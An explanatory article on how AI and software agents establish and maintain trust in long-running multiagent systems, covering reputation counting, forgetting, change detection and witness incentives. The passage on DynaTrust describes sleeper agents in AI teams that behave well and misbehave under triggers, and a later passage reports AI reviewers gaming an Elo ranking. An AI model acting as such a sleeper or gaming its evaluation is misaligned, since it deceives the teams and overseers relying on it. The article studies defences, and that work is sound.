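# Trust between agents in long-lived multiagent systems

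## What does it mean for one agent to trust another in a system that runs for years?

Trust between agents is one computer program's willingness to rely on another for a given task without full proof that the other will perform it. It is studied in multiagent systems, a branch of computer science whose work on trust borrows from economics and research on human cooperation. Programs need trust when they have different owners and cannot inspect each other's workings. An agent loses money or passes on bad work if it relies on the wrong partner, but it must do or check everything itself if it relies on nobody. Long operation makes the choice harder in one respect, because a partner that earned trust in the first year may have a new owner, model or job by the fifth.

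### The basic terms

An *agent* is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) quotes computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's 1997 definition, which adds that an agent sits in an environment and acts there flexibly and on its own. An agent has to trust others because it only partly controls and observes its environment. Here, an *AI agent* is an agent in which a large language model picks the actions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent as repeatedly planning a step, acting through its tools and observing the outcome. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for.

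A *multiagent system* is a set of agents whose results depend on one another's actions. It is an *open system* if agents with different owners can join and leave, and a *long-lived system* if it runs long enough for its agents, membership or conditions to change. Neither definition depends on size. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 AI agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One company ran all of them on one model for one project, so they had far less reason to ask whom they were dealing with than forty agents with forty owners would have over five years of trading.

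Suppose a mail-order company owns an agent that pays another agent at the end of each month to clean up its customer records, which contain duplicate entries, misspelt streets and dates in several formats. Several sellers, each with its own owner, compete for the work. The buyer is the *trustor*, the agent that relies on another, and the seller it picks is the *trustee*. Such purchases are close to happening in practice. In June, Mastercard (2026) launched a payment service for a market in which AI agents buy services and transact with one another, and more than thirty companies were among the first to support it.

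*Trust*, in this example, is the buyer's willingness to hand over the March file. *Trustworthiness* is the seller's actual disposition and ability to clean it. A careful seller is trustworthy on its first day in the market, before anyone trusts it, and buyers can still trust a seller that began skipping records last week. *Reputation* is the overall picture of the seller that other agents' reports give, and each agent that reports its own past dealings is a *witness*. *Verification* is a direct check of a specific claim. Here, the buyer cleans 200 of the returned records itself and compares the results with the seller's.

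The survey *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) defines trust as a belief that the other party will keep its word or return a favour when it could gain more by defecting. If the seller gained nothing by skipping records, the buyer would not have to worry about it doing so deliberately, but would still have to judge whether the seller was competent. The buyer may also believe a seller is good and still refuse to give it a file whose loss would ruin the company, so it is more useful here to treat trust as a willingness to rely on another agent for a particular task.

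Willingness also has the advantage of being measurable. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured it with a survival game in which four agents have to assemble a four-part password. Each agent knows only the answer to its own puzzle. It can pay a coin to check another puzzle, and it dies if it offers a wrong password. If nobody offers one, the game eliminates an agent at random, so endless checking is dangerous too. Chen scripted one of the four players to be right every time, and compared each model with a version of itself that carried nothing over from earlier games. Four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60–85%. Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks a game instead of 4.9, while Gemini 2.5 Flash changed little, making 5.7 instead of 6.2. Trust in this sense is the checking an agent skips because of a partner's record. Each run lasted eleven games, which is long enough to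 show trust forming but far too short to show how it changes over years.

### Three grounds for trust

Reid and colleagues distinguish three grounds that entitle the buyer to skip a check. Trust by *provenance* rests on direct knowledge of where the partner comes from, trust by *mediation* on a third party that vouches for the partner, and trust by *inference from behaviour* on what the partner has done in past dealings.

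If the mail-order company built the cleaning agent itself, the buyer can rely on provenance, because the company knows the agent's model, instructions and permissions, and can inspect the agent when a file comes back wrong. If the buyer uses a marketplace that admits sellers under contract, it can rely on mediation. Singh's *Trustworthy Service Composition*, a paper from the early years of web services (programs that other programs engage over the internet), gives the auction site eBay as the model case. eBay authenticates its sellers, keeps their ratings and, with caveats, stands behind their conduct, but it could not do the same for anyone outside its contracts. If the buyer finds a seller on the open internet, with no common owner and no marketplace, it can rely only on the seller's behaviour. Reputation combines mediation and behaviour, since it reaches the buyer through third parties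 but describes what the seller has done.

Reid and colleagues argue that in the open case, an agent cannot reliably establish a partner's trustworthiness without trustworthy public infrastructure, because behaviour is easy to manipulate. Technical standards for signed claims and identities exist, but there is no widely trusted issuer. They compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt, a free and automated certificate authority, filled for secure websites.

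An issuer would help less than this comparison suggests. Singh points out that a party can have a valid identity and the right permissions and still not act in one's interest, which is why reputation is needed as well as credentials. The buyer could use a certificate to confirm that it is dealing with the same firm as last month, which is very useful, but not to learn whether the firm cleans addresses well. Relying on a central authority is also risky, because if everyone trusts it implicitly and an attacker compromises it, the system has no other check. A sensible buyer will therefore want more than one ground for trust, and will want to know how old each one is, including when the marketplace tested the seller and when the company's engineers last read its instructions.

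### Where the problem came from

Around 2000, researchers expected software agents to trade, search and negotiate all over the internet, and they already saw that trust depends partly on how long an agent runs. In *Trust and Persistence*, Buhler and Huhns (2001) argued that an agent that operates over an extended period can earn a reputation for competence and timeliness, which a short-lived agent cannot. Reputation also requires a persistent identity. They hoped that reputation would protect a community against saboteurs, because a rogue agent would have to do so much useful work to gain any influence that the benefit might outweigh the harm it intended.

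When Ramchurn and colleagues published their survey in 2004, developers seldom gave agents critical or long-lived work, partly because of doubts about whether agents could be trusted. The survey was thus partly a plan for systems that few people had yet built. It describes open systems as changing constantly for as long as they run, and it divides approaches to trust into two levels. At the individual level, an agent forms beliefs about its partners from its own dealings with them, from what others tell it, or from what it knows of their motives. At the system level, designers choose rules under which agents do best by being honest or cannot be dishonest. A rule that protects one side may leave the other unprotected. For example, an English auction, where bidders call their bids aloud, keeps the auctioneer from tampering with the bids but gives the auctioneer no means of learning what the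 goods are really worth to the bidders. Ramchurn and colleagues concluded that both levels are necessary, because rules cannot always secure good conduct without some loss of efficiency, and an agent's own judgement can fail when there is too much it does not know.

Research on individual-level trust grew quickly as online shops, virtual worlds and social networks spread and large numbers of strangers had to deal with one another. By the time of *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014), the aim had become a mathematical rule that adjusts trust with each new piece of evidence. The rule covers both the agents that provide a service and the agents that report on them, since a buyer that listens to witnesses must also decide how far to believe each one.

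### What persistent AI agents have changed

Agents that run indefinitely are now a product, and Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents of this kind, which decide how and when to act across many sessions. Groups of them have run for months. The AI Village, a public experiment, has run for more than a year and grown from four agents to 27. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The agents in *OpenLife* (2026) began recording a trust level for each contact. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) expect an economic layer in which agents transact too quickly and on too large a scale for humans to oversee directly.

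One consequence is that errors can pass from agent to agent. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that when an AI agent relies on another's output, a wrong assumption can become its input without any person inspecting it. ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which several AI agents write software together, do little checking of meaning between stages. Older models of trust mostly had to judge whether a partner delivered. A buyer that judges an AI agent's data cleaning this way may record a success when the file looks immaculate but contains plausible, invented postcodes.

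The market for systems where trust between agents would matter most is still small. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in insurance, finance, online retail and other industries in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected agents to each other. In systems that pass a customer from one agent to the next, often only one agent is active at a time. Most of the evidence on trust between agents over long periods therefore comes from simulations, experiments such as the AI Village, and markets with human traders.

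### What changes during a long life

Three things change while a long-lived system runs: the agents, the membership, and the tasks and surroundings.

An agent can change while its name stays the same. Singh observed that the user of a web service cannot inspect how it works inside, and that the provider may alter it. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) notes that an AI agent can outlive a chat, a session, a model version or the machine that hosts it. The seller that a buyer has used since January may therefore run on a different model in June under the same name and address. Some of the change is *drift*, a gradual shift in behaviour that nobody decided on or announced. The buyer can change in the same ways. If its owner replaces its model, the new model inherits its predecessor's trust in the seller, perhaps through a summary of earlier summaries.

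*Turnover* is the rate at which a system replaces its members as agents join and leave. Newcomers have no record. Some apparent newcomers may be former members; Ramchurn and colleagues describe a seller that delivers poor goods, leaves as soon as it has the money and returns under another identity. Turnover also removes witnesses. If the three agents that had used a seller longest all leave, their reports may survive, but a buyer can no longer question them about what they reported.

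Tasks and surroundings can change even when the agents don't. When the mail-order company expands into Japan, where an address starts with the prefecture and ends with the building, a seller that handled European addresses without error for four years makes many mistakes. Competition can change too. Reid and colleagues imagine a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of rivals and, six months later, faces dozens competing for scarce slots. The agents' arrival is part of what changed the market, so deploying agents because they passed a test can make that test invalid.

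### Whether age helps or hurts

Although trust may become harder to maintain as a system ages, the buyer also gains more evidence about the seller. Suppose the buyer scores each monthly file as good or bad, and the seller delivers a good one with a constant probability *p*. After *n* files, the typical error in the buyer's estimate of *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a seller that is right 90% of the time, the error is about 9 percentage points after one year and about 4 after five. Repeated dealings also give the seller a reason to deliver good files, because a bad one could lose it the next month's order.

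The calculation assumes that the seller's reliability is constant. Suppose the seller is right 95% of the time for four years, and then its owner switches to a cheaper model that is right 70% of the time. After a fifth year, the buyer can expect to have counted 54 good files out of 60. It would put the seller's reliability at 90%, with an apparent error of 4 points, when the true figure is now 70%. A buyer that arrived on the day of the switch would avoid this mistake because it would have only the fifth year's files to count. Its estimate would be right on average but imprecise, with a typical error of 13 points.

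A long record may hurt even a seller that never changes. If it spoils one file in a hundred by chance, it has only about a 55% chance of getting through 60 months without spoiling any. Chen found that AI agents were slower to trust a partner again after a failure than to trust it in the first place, so one good month may not restore the trust a seller loses through an accident.

How much a change hurts the buyer depends heavily on how often it deals with the seller. With one file a day instead of one a month, the buyer would have 365 results from the cheaper model within a year. It could then estimate the seller's new success rate to within two or three percentage points, provided it knew which day the seller switched models.

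## How should an agent learn from its own dealings, and how fast should it forget?

A buyer seldom knows when a seller switched models. Usually it has only a list of good and bad outcomes, from which it must work out how reliable the seller is and whether that has changed. Many trust models for software agents do this by counting outcomes, and they differ mainly in how they treat old ones.

### Counting successes and failures

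The standard way of counting is the Beta model, which Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for online trade. Its name comes from the beta distribution, a family of curves that show how plausible each possible success rate is in the light of the outcomes so far. Before the first dealing, the buyer treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, its estimate of the chance that the next dealing succeeds is

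(*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2).

Before any dealings, the estimate is 1/2. One success raises it to 2/3, and seven successes and one failure give 0.8. Adding 1 to the number of successes and 2 to the total number of dealings is equivalent to starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. These imaginary dealings keep the buyer from concluding after a single good file that the seller never fails, and they matter less as the real counts grow.

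The buyer can also use the counts to calculate how uncertain its estimate is. If the estimate is *m*, the standard deviation of the curve is √(*m*(1 − *m*)/(*s* + *f* + 3)). A seller with seven successes and one failure and a seller with 79 successes and 19 failures both score 0.8, but the standard deviation is about 0.12 for the first and 0.04 for the second. The buyer therefore has far more reason to keep testing the first seller.

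Jøsang and Ismail let a dealing add a fraction to both the success count and the failure count, so removing half the duplicates from a file can count as half a success and half a failure. They also give valuable dealings more weight than trivial ones, since a seller could otherwise build a high score from tiny jobs.

Like any plain average, though, the estimate goes on mixing old outcomes with new ones after the seller has changed.

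### Forgetting old evidence

Jøsang and Ismail dealt with change by adding a *forgetting factor* λ, a number between 0 and 1. Before the buyer records a new outcome, it multiplies both counts by λ. A success turns *s* into λ*s* + 1 and *f* into λ*f*, so the buyer only has to store these two numbers. With λ = 1 it forgets nothing, and with λ = 0 it remembers only the last outcome. For values in between, an outcome that is *n* dealings old has a weight of λⁿ, and the weights add up to at most 1/(1 − λ). This limit is the effective memory, which is 50 dealings for λ = 0.98. There is no sharp cut-off, and an outcome from 50 dealings ago still has 36% of the weight of a new one.

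*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives the example of a partner that succeeds five times and then fails once. Without forgetting, the failure lowers the estimate from 0.86 to 0.75. With heavy forgetting (λ = 0.5), it lowers the estimate from 0.75 to just under 0.5, so one failure cancels the effect of five successes.

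In a long record the difference is much greater. Suppose a seller succeeds 95% of the time for *N* dealings and then silently drops to 50%, and the buyer will leave when its estimate falls to 0.8. The added 1 and 2 barely matter here, so the calculation can ignore them. After *k* further dealings, the buyer that forgets nothing has an average of about

(0.95*N* + 0.5*k*)/(*N* + *k*).

This equals 0.8 when *k* = *N*(0.95 − 0.8)/(0.8 − 0.5), which is *N*/2, so the buyer's delay in leaving grows in proportion to the length of the seller's good record. A buyer with 100 past dealings needs 50 more before it leaves. A buyer with 1,000 needs 500, and about 250 of those will be failures.

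Smaller drops take even longer to show up in the average. The data-cleaning seller that fell from 95% to 70% after 48 monthly files would keep an average above 0.8 for another 72 months. If it had fallen only to 85%, its average would never have reached 0.8.

With λ = 0.98, the weighted average *k* dealings after the drop to 50% is about 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.98ᵏ, which falls to 0.8 after 20 dealings. The result is almost the same whether the seller had been reliable for 300 dealings or 30,000. This is the main reason to use forgetting in a system that runs for years, and designers of systems for AI agents have adopted it. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together. Each agent's voting weight depends partly on Beta scores that decay over time, so that no agent keeps its authority because of an outdated record.

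### What forgetting costs

A buyer that forgets faster also reacts more to bad luck. With λ = 0.9, it would notice the drop to 50% in about four dealings instead of 20, but two failures in a row would lower its weighted average from 0.95 to 0.77. Even a seller that is still right 95% of the time fails twice in a row about once every 420 dealings.

Forgetting also limits how much trust a good seller can earn. With λ = 0.9, the two counts never add up to more than 10, so even a seller with a perfect record has a trust score below 11/12. The same ceiling appears in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), in which AI agents negotiate repeatedly and keep Beta scores of their counterparts. Each agent classifies the others' actions, and a program calculates the scores, which always stay between 1/12 and 11/12. ElSalamouny and colleagues proved a general bound on certainty. By their formula,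 a buyer that uses λ = 0.9 can never be more certain of its estimate than one that has seen ten dealings and forgotten none, although their text gives the figure as eight.

Such a ceiling does little harm if the buyer only wants to know which of two sellers is better, but it matters a great deal for rare, serious failures, such as a leak of customer records. If a seller fails with probability *q*, its chance of completing *n* independent dealings without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. That chance is below 5% when *q* exceeds about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean dealings the buyer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. A buyer that remembers only 50 dealings therefore can't rule out failure rates below about 6%. A seller that leaks one file in a hundred has a 60% chance of leaking none in 50 dealings. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the buyer must remember about 3,000 dealings,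 all of them clean.

An agent thus needs a long memory to detect rare harms but a short one to notice sudden changes quickly. If the buyer's effective memory is *M* dealings, it takes about 0.4*M* dealings to notice that a seller's success rate has fallen from 95% to 50%, and it cannot rule out failure rates below 3/*M*. Doubling the memory halves that threshold but doubles the delay. With a memory of 3,000 dealings, the buyer would need around 1,200 to notice the fall.

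The buyer can keep a permanent count of leaks and a separate, short memory for the ordinary quality of the cleaning. The permanent count is reliable only if the same agent produced the whole record. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that a known change of version should cancel the evidence from before it, but if the change is unannounced, the buyer would keep using the old count.

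How much a long life helps an agent learn about rare harms depends on how often it deals. 3,000 dealings take about four months at one an hour, but 250 years at one a month. At the slower rate, the mail-order company will never learn from its own record alone whether its seller leaks one file in a thousand.

### Why no single rate works

ElSalamouny and colleagues quote a rule from earlier work on peer-to-peer networks, λ = 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of dealings over which the partner's behaviour stays the same. They add that nobody had explained how to estimate *m*.

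They then worked out when forgetting helps. They modeled a partner that moves at random among hidden states, each with its own success rate, and derived a formula for the average squared error of the buyer's estimate. In their main example, the four states have success rates of 100%, 70%, 30% and 0%. If the partner is more likely to leave its current state than to stay in it, the buyer should forget nothing, because the long-run average predicts the next outcome better than recent outcomes do. The buyer should also forget nothing if the partner never changes state. Forgetting helps only when changes happen but not often. When they are very rare, the error depends heavily on the exact value of λ. This is a problem in long-lived systems, where a partner may well be steady for a year or two at a time and the buyer has seen too few changes to know how often they happen.

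Even a well-chosen rate can go out of date. Player and Griffiths (2020), in *Improving trust and reputation assessment with dynamic behaviour*, point out that a partner may change often for a while and then settle down, so the best rate for the first period is wrong for the second. Partners also change at different speeds, so a rate that suits one seller will be too slow or too fast for another. When an owner replaces a seller's model overnight, the buyer would do best to drop every earlier outcome at once, but a forgetting factor keeps mixing old outcomes with new ones for some time. A sliding window, which keeps only the last *n* outcomes, has the same problem.

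Simulations suggest that changes in behaviour are among the hardest conditions for trust models to handle. Lygizou and Kalles (2025) report in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* that, in their earlier tests, frequent shifts in provider quality harmed both their own model and FIRE, an established one, more than any other change they tried. To address this, they have each provider re-evaluate its own work after every job and classify itself as bad if its performance drops too far. This gives a very fast warning but, as Lygizou and Kalles acknowledge, depends on providers being honest.

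Designers must also decide what counts as a step. In the original Beta system, evidence fades with each new rating. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) lists later variants in which it fades with each period or according to its age. The choice matters when a buyer has not used a seller for a long time. If evidence fades only with new ratings, a high score from a year ago stays just as high, even though the seller may have changed since. Fading by age avoids this mistake, but it also makes reliable sellers look like strangers if the buyer seldom uses them.

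### Detecting a change

Instead of fading the whole record a little at each step, the buyer can keep the record and look for the point at which the seller's behaviour changed. The classic method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page devised. The buyer begins by fixing two success rates, the normal one and one that it fears. In the running example these are 95% and 50%. After every dealing it asks how much more likely the outcome would be at the feared rate than at the normal one, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running sum. A failure is ten times as likely at the feared rate, so it adds ln 10, or 2.30. A success is only about half as likely, so it subtracts 0.64. Whenever the sum would fall below zero, the buyer sets it back to zero. In the form given by *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), the rule is

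Λₙ = max(0, Λₙ₋₁ + ln(*p*₁(*x*ₙ)/*p*₀(*x*ₙ))),

where *x*ₙ is the latest outcome, *p*₀ its probability at the normal rate and *p*₁ its probability at the feared rate. The reset to zero is what frees the buyer from the *N*/2 delay, because a seller cannot build up credit during its good years and spend it later.

The buyer raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. A lower threshold gives quicker alarms but more false ones. If the buyer wants an average of at least γ dealings between false alarms, it can set the threshold at ln γ, as in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022). For γ = 10,000, the threshold is 9.21. Four failures in a row reach it, as do five failures with up to three successes among them.

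The average delay after a real change is roughly

ln γ / *D*,

where *D* is the average amount that each dealing adds to the sum once the seller has changed. Its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures the evidence that one observation carries. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the method to the output of language models, explains the formula as a budget: the detector must collect ln γ units of evidence before it may stop, and it gets *D* units per observation. In the example, *D* is half of 2.30 minus half of 0.64, or 0.83. The delay is therefore 9.21/0.83, about 11 dealings, whether the seller had been good for a hundred dealings or a million. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Gary Lorden's work in statistics, recounts how Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM is the best possible method in the limit of very rare false alarms,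 if one judges methods by their worst-case delay.

A small change is much harder to detect, even with the best method. The figures below assume that the buyer guessed the new success rate correctly and accepts one false alarm per 10,000 dealings.

| Success rate falls from 95% to | Evidence per dealing | Approximate delay in dealings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 11 |
| 70% | 0.32 | 28 |
| 90% | 0.021 | 446 |

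A fall to 90% doubles the number of spoiled files, but takes 40 times as long to detect as a collapse to 50%. Detection is even slower if the buyer guesses the new rate wrong. If the buyer tunes its detector to a fall to 50% and the seller slips to 90%, each dealing lowers the sum by about 0.35 on average, so the sum keeps returning to zero. This detector will rarely notice any new rate above 78%. A buyer that worries about drift as well as collapse should run a second detector tuned to a small drop, though it will be slow.

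For the monthly buyer, 28 dealings take more than two years, and a limit of one false alarm in 10,000 months is stricter than anyone needs. If the buyer accepts one false alarm in ten years, the formula gives a delay of around 15 months in detecting the fall to 70%, although the formula is only rough at such low thresholds. All of these delays count only dealings whose outcome the buyer learns. A buyer that trusts the seller enough to check only one file in ten receives 110 files in the time it takes to check 11.

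False alarms add up when an agent has many partners. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey, defines the false alarm rate as the reciprocal of the mean time between false alarms, so the total rate is the sum of the rates for all partners. If an agent deals once a day with each of 1,000 steady partners and gets one false alarm per 10,000 dealings (γ = 10,000), it will wrongly accuse a partner every ten days on average. Raising γ to 10 million makes false alarms a thousand times rarer. Because the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, the wait to detect a real collapse rises from 11 dealings to about 19. That increase is acceptable in a large market, but the same change raises the wait to detect a fall to 90% from 446 dealings to about 780.

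Player and Griffiths tested RaPTaR, a change detection method that does not require the buyer to guess the new rate. It keeps a window of recent outcomes from a group of agents that it assumes behave alike. After each new outcome, it splits the window at one point after another, starting from the most recent end, and compares the two parts with a statistical test. If they differ, it deletes the older part. It also records which behaviour tends to follow which, to anticipate recurring changes.

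In simulations of up to 500 agents over 1,000 rounds, agents that used RaPTaR with the Beta model mostly gained a few per cent more from their dealings than agents with a fixed window or a fixed forgetting factor, λ. In a fully connected network of 20 agents, they averaged 0.59 to 0.60 per round, against 0.578 for λ = 0.9 and 0.564 for λ = 0.99. The improvement came mainly in the rounds after a different group became the best, and the methods did equally well during steady periods. When Player and Griffiths instead used TRAVOS, a trust model that adjusts witnesses' reports for their past accuracy, λ = 0.9 did as well as RaPTaR.

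The result is encouraging but modest, and the set-up favoured quick forgetting. RaPTaR scored best at settings where its test deletes old outcomes on very weak evidence. That does no harm in a simulation where behaviour keeps changing and the score is an average, but a buyer that feared rare leaks would lose the long record it needs. A fixed factor of 0.9 matched the more elaborate method in one case only because it happened to suit that environment, which an agent would not know in advance.

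The simulations also showed that every method did badly when agents always chose the partner that currently looked best, because the agents got no new evidence about other partners and so never saw them improve. Every method did better when agents occasionally dealt with a random partner. Once agents picked at random 30% of the time, though, the losses from bad partners had begun to outweigh the benefit of what the agents learned.

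### Scores in teams of AI agents

An AI agent can also read its past dealings as text and form an impression of a partner, with no explicit forgetting factor. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested language models in repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with histories of different lengths. In one of the two patterns it found, agents tended to defect when they saw no history, cooperated most with a short history, up to about five rounds, and cooperated less as the history grew. Long histories also appeared to slow the recovery of trust after a betrayal. A longer memory makes old grievances last for such agents, without preserving the benefit of past good conduct as it does in the Beta model. Calculating trust in code at least fixes how much each old outcome counts.

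A fixed formula can be slow to remove a bad agent even when it gives failures heavy weight. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defends teams of AI agents against *sleeper agents*, which behave well for a long time and misbehave only under certain conditions. The system keeps a Beta score for each agent, gives an unsafe action far more weight than a safe one, and replaces any agent whose score falls below 0.3. In a case study of 100 turns, a compromised agent's score dropped sharply at turns 7 and 34, recovering somewhat after each drop, and fell below the limit only at turn 69, when it reached 0.226. The agent therefore stayed in the team for 62 turns after the first sharp drop, although the system could still block individual instructions during that time.

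Li and colleagues chose this patience deliberately. They also tried removing an agent after a single failed check, which stopped slightly more attacks (94.8% instead of 92.4%) but wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks instead of 2.2%. Teams also completed only 66.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 84.9%, because language models make enough innocent mistakes that expelling an agent for one of them disrupts the team's work. These figures are averages over four frameworks and five language models, so they are firmer evidence than the single run in the case study.

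The replacement agent's score was about 0.95 by turns 70 to 72, which was higher than its own conduct could justify. Three successes raise an ordinary Beta estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, and they cannot rule out a failure rate of 60%. The score rested almost entirely on the system's assumption that the replacement was sound because it was a fresh copy without the old agent's memory. If the fault had been in the underlying model, the copy would have had it too.

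## Can agents rely on one another's ratings as the years pass?

A company that buys one cleaned file a month would need 250 years to collect 3,000 results about a seller, but 250 such companies could collect them in one year by pooling their results. Reports from witnesses are therefore the obvious way to learn about rare failures, but they help only if the witnesses tell the truth and a rating means the same thing in the fifth year as in the first.

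### Weighting witnesses by their own standing

A plain average of reports gives a liar as much influence as an honest witness. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed weighting each witness's reports by that witness's own reputation. They designed the method for file-sharing networks, where anonymous members were spreading fake files, and assumed that members who supply good files probably also report honestly.

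Each agent *i* first subtracts its bad dealings with agent *j* from its good ones to get a score *s*ᵢⱼ. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that the ratings it gives add up to 1:

*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0)/Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0).

Without this step, an agent could increase its influence simply by handing out enormous scores.

Suppose agents A, B and C do jobs for one another. A has a score of 3 for B and 1 for C, so its ratings are 0.75 and 0.25. B has dealt only with A and gives it a rating of 1. C has a score of 2 for both A and B, so it rates each 0.5. All three agents start with a standing of 1/3. In every round, an agent's new standing is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the rater's current standing. In the first round, A receives 1/3 × 1 from B and 1/3 × 0.5 from C, so its new standing is 0.5.

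| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.479 | 0.406 | 0.115 |
| Final | 0.471 | 0.412 | 0.118 |

EigenTrust is named for the eigenvector of the table of ratings, which gives the agents' final trust values. An agent's ratings of others count for little if the others rate it poorly. In a simulated network of 1,000 agents, the values settled in fewer than ten rounds.

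If two more agents, D and E, join and rate only each other, and all five agents start with a share of 1/5, D and E each keep 1/5 permanently, while C ends with only 0.07. If D then does one honest job for C and earns a score of 1, a little standing passes from C to the pair in every round and never comes back, until D and E hold all the standing in the system.

EigenTrust prevents this with *pre-trusted peers*, a few agents that the designers know to be honest. In every round, a fixed share *a* of all standing goes to them:

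new *t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *a p*ⱼ,

where *t*ⱼ is the standing of agent *j* and *p*ⱼ is its share of the pre-trust. If A is the only pre-trusted peer and *a* is 0.2, D and E end up with about 8% of the standing between them, or with nothing if C never rated D.

In simulations where 40% of the members were malicious and praised one another, the method cut the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%, and some of the remaining fakes came from honest members' mistakes. But a member that supplies genuine files can still give dishonest ratings, and attackers did better when they divided the work to exploit this. Some supplied only genuine files and used the reputation this earned them to praise the others, which supplied only fakes. With 500 genuine uploads, the attackers got about 5,000 fakes accepted, twice as many as when every attacker mixed genuine files with fakes.

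The method's scores have no forgetting factor, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. A forgetting factor would fix this, but the scores still would not show a buyer that every seller was getting worse at the same rate, because they are relative and always add up to 1. The list of pre-trusted peers can also go out of date, so somebody has to review it. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing the network's designers and first members, who have little reason to wreck it, but after five years one of those members may have a new owner and will still receive its share of pre-trust. In newer systems such as *DRF* (2025), AI agents score one another's solutions, and scores from reputable agents count for more. If these systems start from a set of trusted raters, somebody has to review that set too.

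### Paying witnesses for the truth

Weighting gives a witness no reason to report. Jurca and Faltings, in *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management*, point out that any report helps competitors, and that a witness lowers its own relative standing by praising another agent and raises it by making a false complaint. A selfish witness would therefore stay silent or lie.

One proposal uses brokers that sell reputation information and buy reports, paying for a report only if it agrees with the next one about the same agent. If the rated agent cooperates with probability *p*, two consecutive dealings have the same outcome with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is at least one half. In a simulation of this scheme with 10,000 trading agents, of which 1% lied, the liars ended up poorer than the honest agents.

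In a long-lived system, however, the rule discourages the first reports of a decline, which are the most useful ones. If a seller delivers a good file 90% of the time, a witness that always tells the truth earns the payment 82% of the time, while one that always reports success earns it 90% of the time. A witness that has just received a spoiled file benefits from reporting it only if it expects the next buyer to receive one too.

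Agents can rely on one another's ratings only if most witnesses are honest. If a fraction α of witnesses always report the opposite of what happened, a seller with a true success rate of *p* appears to have a rate of *p*(1 − 2α) + α. With 20% liars, a 90% seller looks like a 74% seller and a 10% seller looks like a 26% seller. With 50% liars, every seller appears to have a 50% success rate, and with more than that, bad sellers look better than good ones.

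*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) removes this flaw with *peer prediction*, which pays witnesses for how well their reports predict other reports, not for matching them. Suppose four in five sellers deliver good files 95% of the time and the rest do so half the time. A witness that received a good file from an unknown seller should give the next buyer a 90% chance of a good one, and a witness that received a spoiled file should give a 63% chance. Under the agreement rule, both would report a good file, since both expect the next buyer to get one. Under peer prediction, the system converts each report into the corresponding forecast and scores it against another witness's report. If the payment is 1 minus the squared error, the witness with the spoiled file can expect 0.77 for reporting it as spoiled and 0.69 for reporting it as good.

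Payments to witnesses do not require outside funding. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) balanced the budget by charging each payment to someone whose own report does not affect it.

Honesty is a Nash equilibrium here, so no witness gains by lying as long as the others are honest. But if the others always report success, a witness does best by reporting success too. The method also requires the system and the witnesses to agree on how common good sellers are, and that proportion will change in a market that runs for years. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to train language models, calls such agreement unrealistic and proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can substitute for it. A market of AI agents could easily be large but not diverse if most of its members run on a handful of models.

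*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a related method that doesn't need the system's own forecast. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be, and the system rewards answers that turn out more common than respondents predicted. Even a respondent who expects to be in the minority then does best to answer truthfully.

Paying or ranking agents that rate others may improve the results without making those agents more careful. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System*, simulated a scientific conference with AI reviewers and ranked them using Elo, the rating system used in chess. The chair's decisions became more accurate, but the reviewers learned to exploit the ranking without putting more effort into their reviews.

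### How ratings rose in five markets

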